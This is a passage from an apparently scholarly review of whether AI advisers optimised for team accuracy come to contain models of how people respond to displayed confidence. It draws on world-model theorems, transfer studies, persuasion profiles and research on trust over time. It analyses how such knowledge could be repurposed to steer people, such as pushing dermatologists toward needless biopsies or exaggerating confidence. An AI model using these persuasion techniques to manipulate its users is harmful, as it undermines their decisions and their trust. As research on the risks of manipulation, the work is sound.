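If a display makes half of all dermatologists switch, then $P=0.5$. With $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/9}$, or about 0.24, at depth 11 and at most $\sqrt{0.5/45}$, or about 0.105, at depth 51. The depth-11 guarantee therefore allows any estimate between 26% and 74%. In the mole example, displaying 70% made a quarter of dermatologists switch and displaying 90% made half of them switch. At depth 11 the estimate for the weaker display can be as high as 45%, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the model tells the two displays apart. At depth 51 it does, because the estimates must lie between 16% and 34% for the weaker display and between 39% and 61% for the stronger one.

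The proof uses the agent's choices between two goals to estimate how likely a person is to switch after seeing a given figure. Suppose the agent will show the figure ten times. It can start with one action and then try to get the person to switch at most $k$ times, or start with a different action and try to get them to switch more than $k$ times. Its first action shows which goal it chose. If the person switches half the time, the chance of more than four switches is 62%, and the chance of more than five is 38%. The best agent therefore aims for "more than $k$" when $k$ is four or lower, and for "at most $k$" when $k$ is five or higher. The change at five out of ten gives an estimate of 50%. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 could change goals anywhere from four to six, so its choices give a less precise estimate. Showing the figure ten times corresponds to a depth of 21, because each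 showing takes two steps and the opening action adds one.

The agent therefore "contains" a model in the sense that anyone who can give it enough goals can reconstruct the probabilities, even without access to its internal workings. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If a user accepts absurd advice one time in fifty, the depth-51 bound allows an error of about 3 percentage points, so the recovered model could put the chance at zero.

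The researchers tested the method on artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. Still, the average error of the recovered probabilities at depth 50 fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. But they had built each agent around an explicit learned model, then recovered the probabilities without looking at it. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction method tolerates imperfect agents, but not that an agent built without a model comes to have one.

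The theorem's condition is a bigger difficulty for the argument about advisers. The agent must achieve every goal up to depth $n$ nearly as well as possible, and those goals include getting a dermatologist to order ten needless biopsies in a row. Such an agent already has the dual-use competence that critics worry about, regardless of what it represents internally. Critics need a theorem that starts from competence at one benevolent goal, because this one doesn't cover a system whose only goal is team accuracy.

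The proof needs only about $n$ of the either-or goals for each transition, fewer than the theorem assumes, and Richens and colleagues suspect that many other sets of simple tasks would also work. But an adviser's training normally includes nothing like "get this person to give way at most four times in ten", so its designers have no reason to expect it to be good at such goals.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that the condition is unrealistic for any agent. They consider imperfect agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal, and prove that none of them can keep its failure rate below a fixed level at every depth. They therefore look at one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that test a particular transition, its choices determine that probability to within

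$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P),$$

whatever it gets wrong elsewhere. For $P=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=11$ this is about 0.08, much tighter than 0.24, although increasing $n$ alone can never bring it below 0.03. Their certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it's a way of confirming an agent's knowledge where the facts are already known. The result suits the defenders' view that what an adviser learns stays narrow, because an agent that is good at moving dermatologists on moles would have an accurate model of that and perhaps of nothing else.

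### Advice that ends with one decision

Most of the advisers described so far display one figure, after which the person decides and the system receives its reward. That is a goal of depth 1, and the bound in the main theorem guarantees nothing at $n=1$ because it involves a division by zero. Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem to find out whether this was a weakness of their proof or a fact about short-sighted agents. It covers myopic agents, which care only about the immediate result of their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal for every immediate goal, its choices place no limits on any individual transition probability.

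The proof is short. To be optimal for immediate goals, an agent needs only a list of the best action for each state and target. If all actions in an environment have the same effect, they are equally good, so any list is correct, whatever the probabilities are. Someone who has only the list can't rule out such an environment.

That environment is odd because nothing the agent does matters there. A less extreme example with two dermatologists shows the same thing. The figures, made up for illustration, are the chances that each dermatologist orders a biopsy after seeing the display.

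| Display | First dermatologist | Second dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| "malignant, 90%" | 95% | 51% |
| "malignant, 70%" | 60% | 50% |
| "benign, 90%" | 2% | 49% |

Suppose one dermatologist does almost whatever the screen suggests and another barely notices it. For both, the best display for producing a biopsy is "malignant, 90%", and the best display for preventing one is "benign, 90%". An optimal myopic agent would therefore follow the same two rules with each of them, and nobody could work out from those rules how credulous either dermatologist is.

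This favours the narrow reply, because a system can get the best possible results from a one-shot display without having learned in detail how people respond. It is much less reassuring about misuse. The theorem rules out limits on individual probabilities, but the list still ranks the displays by how well they produce each decision. The clinic's owner, who wants biopsies, needs only the first line of the list. An agent can therefore choose the best display for every immediate target without having a predictive model.

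In a simple case, the ranking is also all that a helpful adviser needs. Suppose the AI gives its recommended answer a probability $p$ of being right, the person's first answer is the opposite one, and the display $a$ makes them switch with probability $s(a)$, whether or not the advice is right. The chance that the final decision is correct is

$$p\,s(a)+(1-p)\,(1-s(a))=(1-p)+(2p-1)\,s(a).$$

Whenever $p$ is above one half, team accuracy rises with $s(a)$, so the most persuasive display is best whether the AI is 55% or 95% sure. The helpful system and the clinic's version would show the same figure, and neither would need an estimate of how often it works.

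An adviser trained only for team accuracy doesn't quite learn the whole list. With two possible decisions there are only two targets, and training includes both because some moles are malignant and some are not. But the system learns to steer people to a "malignant" verdict only on moles it rates as likely malignant. The clinic's owner wants that verdict on harmless moles, where people are probably harder to persuade, and the myopic theorem has no bearing on whether the same steering works there.

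### Learning more than necessary

The theorems concern what an agent must contain, and a real system may well contain more. Vodrahalli and colleagues, for example, built a response model for a one-shot display that didn't strictly need one. When data are scarce, predicting people's responses is often the easiest way to find a good display, because what the system learns from one figure helps it judge others.

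Many training methods also store more than a list of best actions. They estimate the expected reward of each action and then choose the highest. For an adviser rewarded for team accuracy, such estimates contain the switching rates in a thin disguise. Rearranging the formula above gives

$$s(a)=\frac{v(a)-(1-p)}{2p-1},$$

where $v(a)$ is the expected reward from display $a$. In the mole example, where $p$ is 0.7, the formula turns success rates of 40% and 50% back into switching rates of 25% and 50%. It fails only when $p$ is exactly one half, because then it makes no difference to accuracy whether the person switches.

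*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an agent's memory is good enough to estimate the value of each action for a suitable set of test goals, each checking one prediction about the next step, one can decode approximate transition probabilities from it. Here the single goal of team accuracy is enough, because in a task with two answers the reward depends on only one unknown fact about the person. With more possible answers, one goal would reveal less.

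So two advisers can display identical figures, yet a thief who copied them would get a ranking from one that stores only its choices and a model of how people respond from one that stores its reward estimates. Designers who want to argue that their system's knowledge is narrow would need to know which of these it stores. Deleting the estimates after training would remove the switching rates, but the system would still contain the most persuasive display.

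### People as an environment

The main theorem's four assumptions about the environment suit a board game better than a person. The number of states is finite, every state is reachable from every other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the complete state.

Assuming a finite number of states is not much of a problem, since a screen can show only so many figures, but assuming constant probabilities is harder to accept. In the proof, the agent repeatedly returns to the same state and tries the same action, with the same chance of success each time. A dermatologist who has seen the same mole with the same figure 25 times is no longer in the state they started in. George and colleagues' work on learning games, described earlier, also suggests that adversaries change how people respond during the game.

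A theorist could make the probabilities constant again by including the person's memory and trust in the state, so that someone who has caught the adviser exaggerating is in a different state with its own probabilities. But then some states may no longer be reachable from others, because that person may never fully trust the adviser again. Constant probabilities and a path from every state to every other are therefore hard to satisfy together when people have long memories.

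They fit better if each trial involves a new person. A website that shows advice to thousands of strangers returns to roughly the same state with every visitor, and the transition probability is the share of visitors who switch. An agent that achieved many different multi-step goals with such a crowd would have to contain a decent model of the average visitor. That model would contain little information about any individual, but it would be enough for someone who wanted to mislead visitors in bulk.

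*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two other restrictions. The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation, whereas the extension also covers agents that choose partly at random and environments that the agent can't fully see. The extension requires a failure rate below one half and gives a looser guarantee. An agent allowed a failure rate of one half could toss a coin between every pair of alternatives, and its choices would reveal nothing. With $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$ as before, the two bounds compare as follows.

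| Goal depth | Largest error, original theorem | Largest error, 2026 extension |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.19 |
| 501 | 0.033 | 0.046 |

At depth 11 the extension guarantees nothing, since an estimate of a 50% chance can't be wrong by more than 0.5 anyway.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals suffice for agents that don't randomize. Each goal lets the agent choose between getting the person to switch several times in a row and having them refuse several times in a row. If the person switches a quarter of the time, one switch has a 25% chance, four refusals in a row have a 32% chance and five have a 24% chance. An optimal agent therefore chooses four refusals over one switch, but one switch over five refusals, which narrows the switching rate to between about 24.5% and 27.6%. The number of goals the proof needs grows only in proportion to the depth. This makes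 the theorem's conditions easier for a real agent to meet, but the goals still have to be about how often the person switches.

Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states, which sounds the most relevant to people because an adviser never sees what someone believes, is less surprising than it looks. The goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. The best way to achieve the goals in his proof is to act at random after the first step, because nothing penalizes the agent for taking a long time. He expects a time penalty might make the result false. He also notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities.

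An adviser rewarded for the button that a person presses has a goal of that last kind. Its success depends on observed decisions, so the extension gives no reason to think that it must model the beliefs behind them. That would change if the system were rewarded for what people privately believe, for instance through later surveys. The extension also keeps the assumption that probabilities never change. An adviser that optimizes over months of work with the same person is no longer myopic, but it violates that assumption. If it has only one goal, the main theorem still doesn't apply to it.

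### Advisers that must cope with change

Another result does not require the agent to have many goals. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt asked what an agent must know to keep performing well when its environment changes. As Yamin and colleagues summarize it, any agent whose losses stay small across a rich enough set of interventions on the process that generates its data must have learned an approximate causal model of that process. A causal model describes which variables tend to occur together and what would happen if someone changed one of them.

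Suppose an adviser's records show that people followed its advice 80% of the time when it displayed 90% confidence, and 40% of the time when it displayed 60%. The high figures went with easy questions, on which people already half-knew the answer. This pattern predicts reliance well as long as the displayed figure keeps tracking difficulty. If a designer starts showing 90% on hard questions too, the 80% may no longer hold, because it was partly due to the questions being easy. To perform well both before and after the change without new data, an adviser would need an estimate of how much of the effect came from the figure itself.

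A new claim about the adviser's accuracy is a change of this type, because such claims altered how much displayed confidence mattered in the 2021 study by Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues. An adviser would have to allow for this effect to perform well whatever accuracy the instructions claimed.

Richens and colleagues infer that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Their example involves two variables that change together, which in advice could be how hurried users are and how readily they follow the advice on the screen. An agent can pursue any goal if it knows how often hurry and compliance occur together, even if it doesn't know which causes which. But if the hospital introduces a time limit that makes everyone hurry, the agent does need to know, because the limit will make people more compliant if hurry causes compliance but not if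 compliant people simply finish sooner.

Changes in who is using the system have a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues study an agent that faces one of several environments without knowing which. If two environments call for different actions in the same situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have something in its memory that distinguishes them. For example, some users might follow advice only when it shows more than 86% confidence, while others dismiss anything above 85% as boasting. No single figure works for both groups, so a near-optimal adviser has to detect which group a user belongs to. If the boldest display works about equally well for everyone, as may have been true of the paintings, the theorem doesn't require the adviser to distinguish between users.

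The causal result supports step 2 for a product that a company trains once and sells to many hospitals with different staff, instructions and caseloads. Helping people reliably under all those conditions would require knowledge of what makes them follow advice, even if team accuracy were the only goal. But the theorem assumes that the agent must handle new conditions without fresh data. A hospital that collects new responses every month and refits a simple display rule can keep its advice working through many changes, and the rule only has to contain the current month's best figure.

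## Whether the model carries over to other tasks and other people

A hospital that refits its display rule every month only needs a response model that works on its current staff, but a model reused elsewhere must still predict people's responses when something important has changed. The direct way to check this is to fit a model in one setting, try it in another and measure how much accuracy it loses. Researchers studying AI advice have mostly fitted a new model for each task, as Li and Yin did for explanations, so some of the best evidence on transfer comes from neighbouring fields.

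### What a model loses when the people or the questions change

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, measured how much accuracy models lose when they are applied to new samples of people making a simple kind of choice. They gathered 44 samples of people who had priced gambles, for instance by naming the sure amount they would value as much as an even chance of $10. They fitted several models to one sample and tested them on another. Some were economic theories with a few parameters, including a version of the prospect theory that Nizri and colleagues used to correct displayed confidence. The others were flexible machine-learning methods, such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees and assumes nothing about how people weigh risks.

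When the training and test data came from the same sample, the flexible methods were slightly better, beating the theories in 38 of the 44 samples. Even so, prospect theory's error was only 6% higher than the random forest's on average. Across samples, the theories held up better. Andrews and colleagues divided each model's error by the lowest error any of the models could reach when fitted to the new sample. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both could transfer almost perfectly, but the random forest's error was much higher in the cases where it transferred poorly.

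The main cause seems to have been a change in the questions. Thirty of the samples came from a single study of 30 countries, in which nearly all participants priced the same 27 gambles. Among those samples, the random forest's errors carried over about as well as prospect theory's. Andrews and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which people value an even chance of $10 at $3. A model fitted to that answer must then price a gamble that pays $20 with 10% probability and otherwise $10, which people in the example value at $11. A decision tree fitted only to the first gamble predicts $3 again. A theory with a parameter for how much people dislike risk, estimated from the first answer, predicts just under $11.

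The random forest did worst when it was trained on samples in which every gamble had the same two prizes. According to a simple rule fitted to the results, its error was about 5.5 times prospect theory's in those cases and about 1.4 times in the rest. Many advisers similarly have records that cover one kind of question and a narrow range of displayed figures. These gambling studies did not involve advice, but they suggest that a response model with many adjustable weights would lose the most accuracy on a new task. A model with a few well-chosen parameters would carry over better, and it would also contain less information about the people whose responses it was fitted to.

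Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues refitted their two-stage model of advice use to data from about 200 people in Britain and 200 in Asia, as well as from the 37 dermatologists. The table shows their coefficients as changes in the odds that a person uses the advice at all.

| Group | Person is surer of their own answer | Advice is more confident | Advice agrees with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
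| Americans, four tasks | −44% | +24% | −79% |
| British, paintings and sarcasm | −39% | +16% | −69% |
| Asian, paintings and sarcasm | −30% | +15% | −78% |
| Dermatologists, biopsies | −41% | +30% | −46% |

The first two columns show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. These effects all point the same way in every group, which is encouraging for reusing the model. But the researchers estimated each row from that group's own data and didn't report how well a model fitted to Americans predicts what a dermatologist will do, which a test of transfer needs. Another coefficient changed sign between groups. Americans used advice more when they thought its source was better at the task, but the estimate for dermatologists was negative. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues describe the signs as consistent, and with so few doctors the reversal could easily be chance.

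The display rule that Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted to American data also improved decisions in Britain, so it transferred to other people. However, it had only two parameters and was tested on the same kinds of question.

Groups with similar coefficients can also have very different baseline rates of accepting advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares lay people answering questions about art with professionals judging skin lesions. When correct advice contradicted their first answer, the lay people adopted it 31% of the time and the professionals 10%. When the advice was wrong, the lay people gave up a correct answer about 33% of the time and the professionals about 15%. Applying the lay rates to the professionals would predict about three times as many successful corrections as there were. Both the task and the people differed, so the comparison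 can't show which was responsible.

### Types of decision maker

People who do the same task also differ. Lu, Amin Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Mix and Match*, replaced the average user of earlier models with a mixture of types. In their model, a decision maker forms a judgement, combines their own confidence in the AI's answer with the AI's confidence in it, and works out whether accepting the answer is worthwhile. Each type has its own perceived penalty for a wrong decision and its own sensitivity, meaning how sharply its behaviour changes as accepting becomes more attractive. The researchers fitted the model to data from three kinds of task and used a statistical criterion to choose the number of types.

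| Task | Perceived penalty | Sensitivity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.81 | 2.41 | 26% |
| | 0.92 | 4.72 | 74% |
| Loans | 0.44 | 3.24 | 29% |
| | 0.52 | 4.73 | 38% |
| | 0.66 | 7.25 | 33% |
| Income | 0.61 | 1.83 | 13% |
| | 0.93 | 4.40 | 87% |

In each task, the types that perceive the lowest penalty accept advice at lower confidence, so they are the closest here to credulous users. The majority types for diabetes and income are nearly identical, so a model of the typical user might have transferred between those two tasks. It would probably have done badly on loans, where no type perceives a penalty above 0.66.

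That is only a guess from the parameters, because Lu, Amin Mahmood and colleagues trained on 80% of the decisions in each task and tested on the remaining 20%. Within tasks, the mixture assigned better probabilities to people's decisions than any of the alternatives. The gain in accuracy was smaller and less consistent. The mixture correctly predicted 63% of decisions on loans, compared with 65% for a standard classifier, and 77% on diabetes, compared with 75%.

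The model also assigns a blend of types to each decision, based on similar cases in the training data, and it allows one person to behave like different types on different cases. It can therefore predict that a certain kind of loan application will attract trusting behaviour without identifying any trusting people. A manipulator could still use that prediction, but it is as much about situations as about people.

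### Whether credulity is one trait

If some people are credulous regardless of subject, a system that identifies them in one task has learned something useful for every other task. Psychologists disagree about whether this general credulity exists.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. It starts from the premise that communication must benefit listeners on the whole, or they would stop listening. Speakers often gain by misleading, so listening stays worthwhile only if listeners filter what they hear. They check the source, such as whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and the content, mainly whether a claim fits with what they already believe.

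Mercier, one of the paper's co-authors, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns change far fewer minds than people suppose, and that people go wrong more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. The experiments on advice mostly support his view. People move only a third to a half of the way towards advice, and in Berger and colleagues' datasets they rejected about two thirds of the advice that would have corrected an error.

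This kind of vigilance gives less protection against a tuned adviser than it might seem to, because displayed confidence is one of the cues listeners use to judge a source. Participants in the slider experiments, for instance, had no way of catching an adviser that exaggerated its confidence. People also generally discount reliable sources, yet Ota and colleagues' participants leaned towards sources that were no better than a coin toss, so the same person could be too cautious with good advice and too trusting with bad.

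Other researchers measure gullibility as a trait. Teunisse, Case and colleagues (2020), in *I Should Have Known Better*, defined it as a tendency to accept a false premise despite signs that the source is untrustworthy. Their 12-item questionnaire has two parts, one on being easily persuaded and one on missing such signs. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We Will Make You Like Our Research*, built a 54-item scale of susceptibility to persuasion. It has ten subscales, which is a reason to doubt that a single quantity underlies them all.

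Questionnaire answers can also agree with one another much better than behaviour does. *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) found that people's descriptions of their own risk-taking pointed to a common trait, while their choices in different laboratory games were only weakly related. Evidence for a trait of credulity therefore has to come from what people do when they receive advice.

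*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* reports one such result. In the art task, the AI was wrong on five questions and right on 19. Participants who ended up with more correct answers on the five tended to have fewer on the 19 (a correlation of −0.42). This suggests that people differed more in how much advice they took, whatever its quality, than in how well they could tell good advice from bad, because those who were better at telling the difference should have done well on both sets. The tendency to take advice looks like a trait, at least over the course of one task, but the correlations were weaker among the professionals judging skin lesions.

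In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 participants each did three tasks with an AI and reported how accurate they thought it was. Someone whose belief at the end of one task was a standard deviation above average started the next about a third of a standard deviation above average. On its own, a link of that strength would explain about a ninth of the variation in people's expectations. Once the researchers controlled for the participant's impression, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task had no detectable effect on those expectations.

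A system that knew how much someone trusted it on one task could therefore predict their trust on the next task slightly better. But this is trust in an AI within a single session, so it may not reveal much about how the same person would treat a salesman, or even the same AI a month later. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) cites earlier findings that reliance on AI varies with demographics and personality, which also suggests some stable differences between people. These findings don't show a general credulity that a system could measure once and use everywhere.

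### Persuasion profiles

*Selecting Effective Means to Any End* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2010) considers systems that learn what persuades a particular person, which is different from learning how easily that person is persuaded. A shop might find that one customer responds to expert endorsements and another to hearing that an item is nearly sold out. Kaptein and Eckles use the term "persuasion profile" for a set of estimates of how well each kind of appeal works on one person.

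An ordinary recommender system learns what someone likes, but knowing a person's taste in music is of limited use for selling them insurance. Kaptein and Eckles argued that a persuasion profile doesn't have this limit because it describes the means of persuading someone, whatever the goal. A profile compiled by a bookshop could help a charity, a political campaign or a fraudster. They also pointed out that a system using such profiles doesn't need to tell people that it is adapting to them, and usually works better if it doesn't. Their paper is the most explicit statement of the fourth step of the argument about advisers, that changing the goal leaves the knowledge intact.

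The claim depends on people differing a good deal in which appeals move them, and on those differences persisting when the goal changes. In a later paper, *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion* (2012), Kaptein and Eckles found that the differences between people were large compared with the average effect of an appeal. There is less evidence that the differences persist across goals. Kaptein and other colleagues used a questionnaire about people's general susceptibility to different appeals to help choose text messages that encouraged them to snack less. The questionnaire wasn't about snacking, so this is some evidence that a profile can serve a goal it wasn't made for. However, this is only one goal, and the profile was based on what people reported about themselves.

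Political campaigns are a harder test because they have strong reasons to tailor messages and a great deal of data. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, pretested advertisements on American policy issues and used machine learning to pick the best one for each person. When all the messages aimed at the same policy attitude, targeting beat the alternative strategies by an estimated 70% or more on average. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues, and targeting on more than one personal characteristic brought no detectable further gain, which suggests that a detailed profile adds little to a single fact such as someone's party.

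Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found even less benefit from personalization in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 personal details of some of their 8,587 participants and had it write political messages tailored to them. The messages were persuasive overall. Tailored messages shifted opinion by about 4.8 percentage points and untailored ones by about 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

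These studies tailored the content of messages to people's backgrounds, whereas a persuasion profile records which appeals have worked on a person before. A good profile might work better than a list of demographic facts. Even so, the political results resemble the experiment on paintings, where displaying near-certainty to everyone did as well as a rule fitted to people's responses. In both cases, most of the effect came from methods that work on nearly everybody. This makes personal profiles less valuable, but it doesn't make manipulation harder, since a message that works on most people needs no profile.

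### Centaur and the general prediction of choice

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents Centaur, an attempt at a general model of human choice. Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out in ordinary language. Centaur reads a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far and predicts the next choice. Researchers can therefore apply it to any experiment they can describe in words, which they can't do with a model that has 12 fixed inputs.

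Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted the behavior of participants outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. They then tested it on tasks further from that data. They changed the story around a familiar experiment, then its structure, for instance by offering three options where the training data had only two. Finally, they tested it on logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. Centaur still predicted behavior better than the untuned language model in these tests. If similar results held for advice, they would be the best available evidence of generality across tasks.

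Some of that generality comes from the language model underneath. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur inherits its mathematical ability from Llama. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports on 14 similar models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. The larger models were better only at predicting kinds of experiment they had not trained on, as one would expect if transfer depends largely on the broad knowledge in a large language model. The models also changed which information they used to suit the task, which is hard to explain if they rely only on shortcuts, such as expecting people to repeat their last choice.

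Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of the mind and towards a unified model of behaviour with no cognition in it. This is a serious objection to Centaur as psychology, but it matters much less for dual use, because someone who wants to steer people needs to know what they will do but not why. The choice of participants is a more important limitation here. Ryan Whalen reported in the news site *The Debrief* that the data came mainly from educated people in industrialized Western countries. He quoted Binz as saying that other researchers still need to validate the model.

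Psych-101 also doesn't follow the same person from one experiment to another, so Centaur learned how people in general behave but could not learn whether an individual's habits persist. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected the missing data from 601 Americans, who each did six of 12 tasks. The tasks involved learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, sorting and estimating things, and dealing with other people. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict a person's choices in one task from a record of what the same person had done in another, and tested it on people left out of the training data.

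To test how much the personal record mattered, they replaced it with a stranger's or left it out. The table converts their scores into the typical probability the model gave each piece of the person's actual answer.

| Kind of task | Person's own record | Stranger's record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 46.1% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Risks and delays | 45.4% | 42.4% | 41.1% |
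| Sorting and estimating | 45.8% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| Dealing with others | 34.5% | 32.7% | 32.5% |

The person's own record always helped, so something about individuals persists across tasks. The gain was at most three points over a stranger's record and about four over no record, and for sorting and estimating it was one point or less. The gains almost vanished when Asano and colleagues withheld a task from training altogether. The model then beat their version of Centaur on nine of the 12 tasks, but on seven of those nine the difference in log loss was below 0.01, too small to matter.

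Asano and colleagues also built a version of Centaur on the same 8-billion-parameter model. In their main comparison, it predicted people worse than the untuned language model did on tasks about risks and delays and on tasks about sorting and estimating. In a separate task-by-task comparison, it beat the untuned model on all 12 tasks. Whether training on 160 experiments helped with new ones therefore depended on the test, and the published Centaur, which is nearly nine times larger, may behave differently. The mixed result is still a reason not to assume that more data on people always gives a more general model of them.

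In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave a language model scores for a few character traits and asked it to play economic games accordingly. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to match human choices closely, and the scores that fitted an individual also predicted that person's behaviour in games with different rules. The *HugAgent* benchmark (2025) is closer to persuasion. It tests how well AI systems predict changes in 54 people's beliefs about healthcare, surveillance and zoning. Systems with a person's full record did better than those that looked up parts of it, but all of them fell short of the human ceiling, whichever of the three subjects the researchers left out. Even the stronger systems did worse than chance on three to six of the 54 people.

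Asano and colleagues found that a person's habits of choice carry over weakly from one task to another. None of their 12 tasks involves taking advice, so it is an assumption that deference to an adviser carries over just as weakly. The link in trust between successive tasks is the closest thing to a direct measurement, and it is also modest, at about a third of a standard deviation.

### Which directions of generality have the most support

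The evidence for generality is strongest across targets. Li and Yin's response models and Dezfouli and colleagues' model of how people invest were each used for two quite different targets without new data. Kaptein and Eckles' point about means and ends may explain why this works. The evidence covers targets within the same task, with the kinds of advice or rewards already in the model's training data, and it is weaker for targets that call for extreme displays.

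The evidence on whether these models carry over to other people is mostly favorable. The two-parameter display rule worked in another country, the effects in the advice model had the same direction in every group, and models of gambling carried over well between countries when the questions stayed the same. Professionals are the main exception. They accept far less advice than lay people, and nearly all the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited lay people.

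The evidence on transfer across tasks is mixed. Centaur can predict choices in experiments unlike those it trained on, but knowing a person's habits in one task helps only a little in predicting their choices in another, and flexible models can fail badly when the questions change. None of the studies described here took a model of how people respond to advice, trained it on one task, and tested it on another.

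The claim that a model carries over from one form of AI assistance to another has the least support. The main attempt at this kind of generality is *Decoding AI's Nudge*, where Li and colleagues describe several forms of assistance in one framework: a recommendation shown at once, one shown after the person has answered, and an explanation alone. They estimated how each participant responded from half of that person's decisions and predicted the other half. They also used the framework to show that people with different cognitive styles respond differently. These results show that the same kind of mathematics can describe several forms of assistance, but not that what the model learns from one form applies to another. To show that, they would have had to fit the model to people who saw a recommendation and use it, without refitting, to predict people who saw only an explanation.

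## Repeated use: tracking trust over time

A response model can become inaccurate even when the task, the person and the display stay the same, because people learn from experience with an adviser. Participants in the slider experiments got no feedback, so the adviser's mistakes could not lower their trust. A dermatologist who gets biopsy results will eventually see advice shown with 90% confidence turn out wrong, and may then give less weight to the next advice shown with that confidence.

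### How a displayed figure loses its effect

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tracked users' trust in AI over time with a betting game. Participants saw a question, an AI's answer and its confidence. They bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and learned the result immediately. The questions had made-up premises, so participants could not know or look up the answers, and the displayed confidence was their main guide. A control group saw 60 questions on which the AI was right about 70% of the time and usually showed more confidence when it was right. Another group saw the same mixture, except that answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and appeared with 70% to 100% confidence.

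The control group bet 7 cents on average and judged the AI's answers correctly 89% of the time. The group that saw the five confident mistakes bet 5 cents and judged correctly 78% of the time. That group then earned about 4.0 cents a question, compared with the control group's 5.2, although the AI had gone back to behaving as it did for the control group. Five right answers shown with very low confidence lowered bets less, but they cut earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents.

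In a further test, a single confident mistake had no clear effect, but nine reduced later earnings from 5.3 to 2.9 cents a question. People who had seen nine mistakes slowly got better again at telling when the AI was right, with 72% accuracy up to the fortieth question and 84% after it. Their bets hardly rose, from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, and stayed a cent below the control group's. Mistrust also spread from one topic to another. When the researchers mixed trivia with mathematics and made the AI confidently wrong on only one of them, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that topic and 0.53 cents on the other.

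Feedback can also increase trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people who learned the outcomes generally came to trust an accurate AI more. But their trust dropped after a case where the AI did worse than they would have, and their next judgement was less accurate.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tried to predict the size of each bet. A model that used only the displayed confidence was off by 2.9 cents on average, hardly better than the 3.2 cents from always guessing the same amount. Adding a summary of the person's earlier bets and judgements cut the error to 2.0 cents, and a recurrent network that followed the whole sequence cut it to 1.8. History helped much less in predicting whether the person would agree with the AI, raising accuracy only from 82% to 85%. A model without history can therefore usually predict whether someone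 will agree, but it is poor at predicting how much they will bet. The researchers tested these models on only about 18 people, so the figures are rough.

### Whether people notice modest exaggeration

Five confident mistakes in a row are easy to notice, and a tuned adviser would normally exaggerate less. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the source of the earlier result on understated confidence, tested a smaller distortion in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Participants practised on ten photographs, answered questions about the AI, and then judged 30 more photographs without feedback.

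In the first experiment, participants received no feedback during practice either. In the second, the researchers told participants beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, gave feedback after each practice photograph, and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. Each cell below gives the result without this help, then with it.

| Average displayed confidence | Recognised the miscalibration | Trust in the AI's predictions | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (points) |
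|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29%, 76% | 5.0, 4.4 | 40%, 45% | 6.5, 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | 5.2, 5.0 | 57%, 59% | 11.9, 12.5 |
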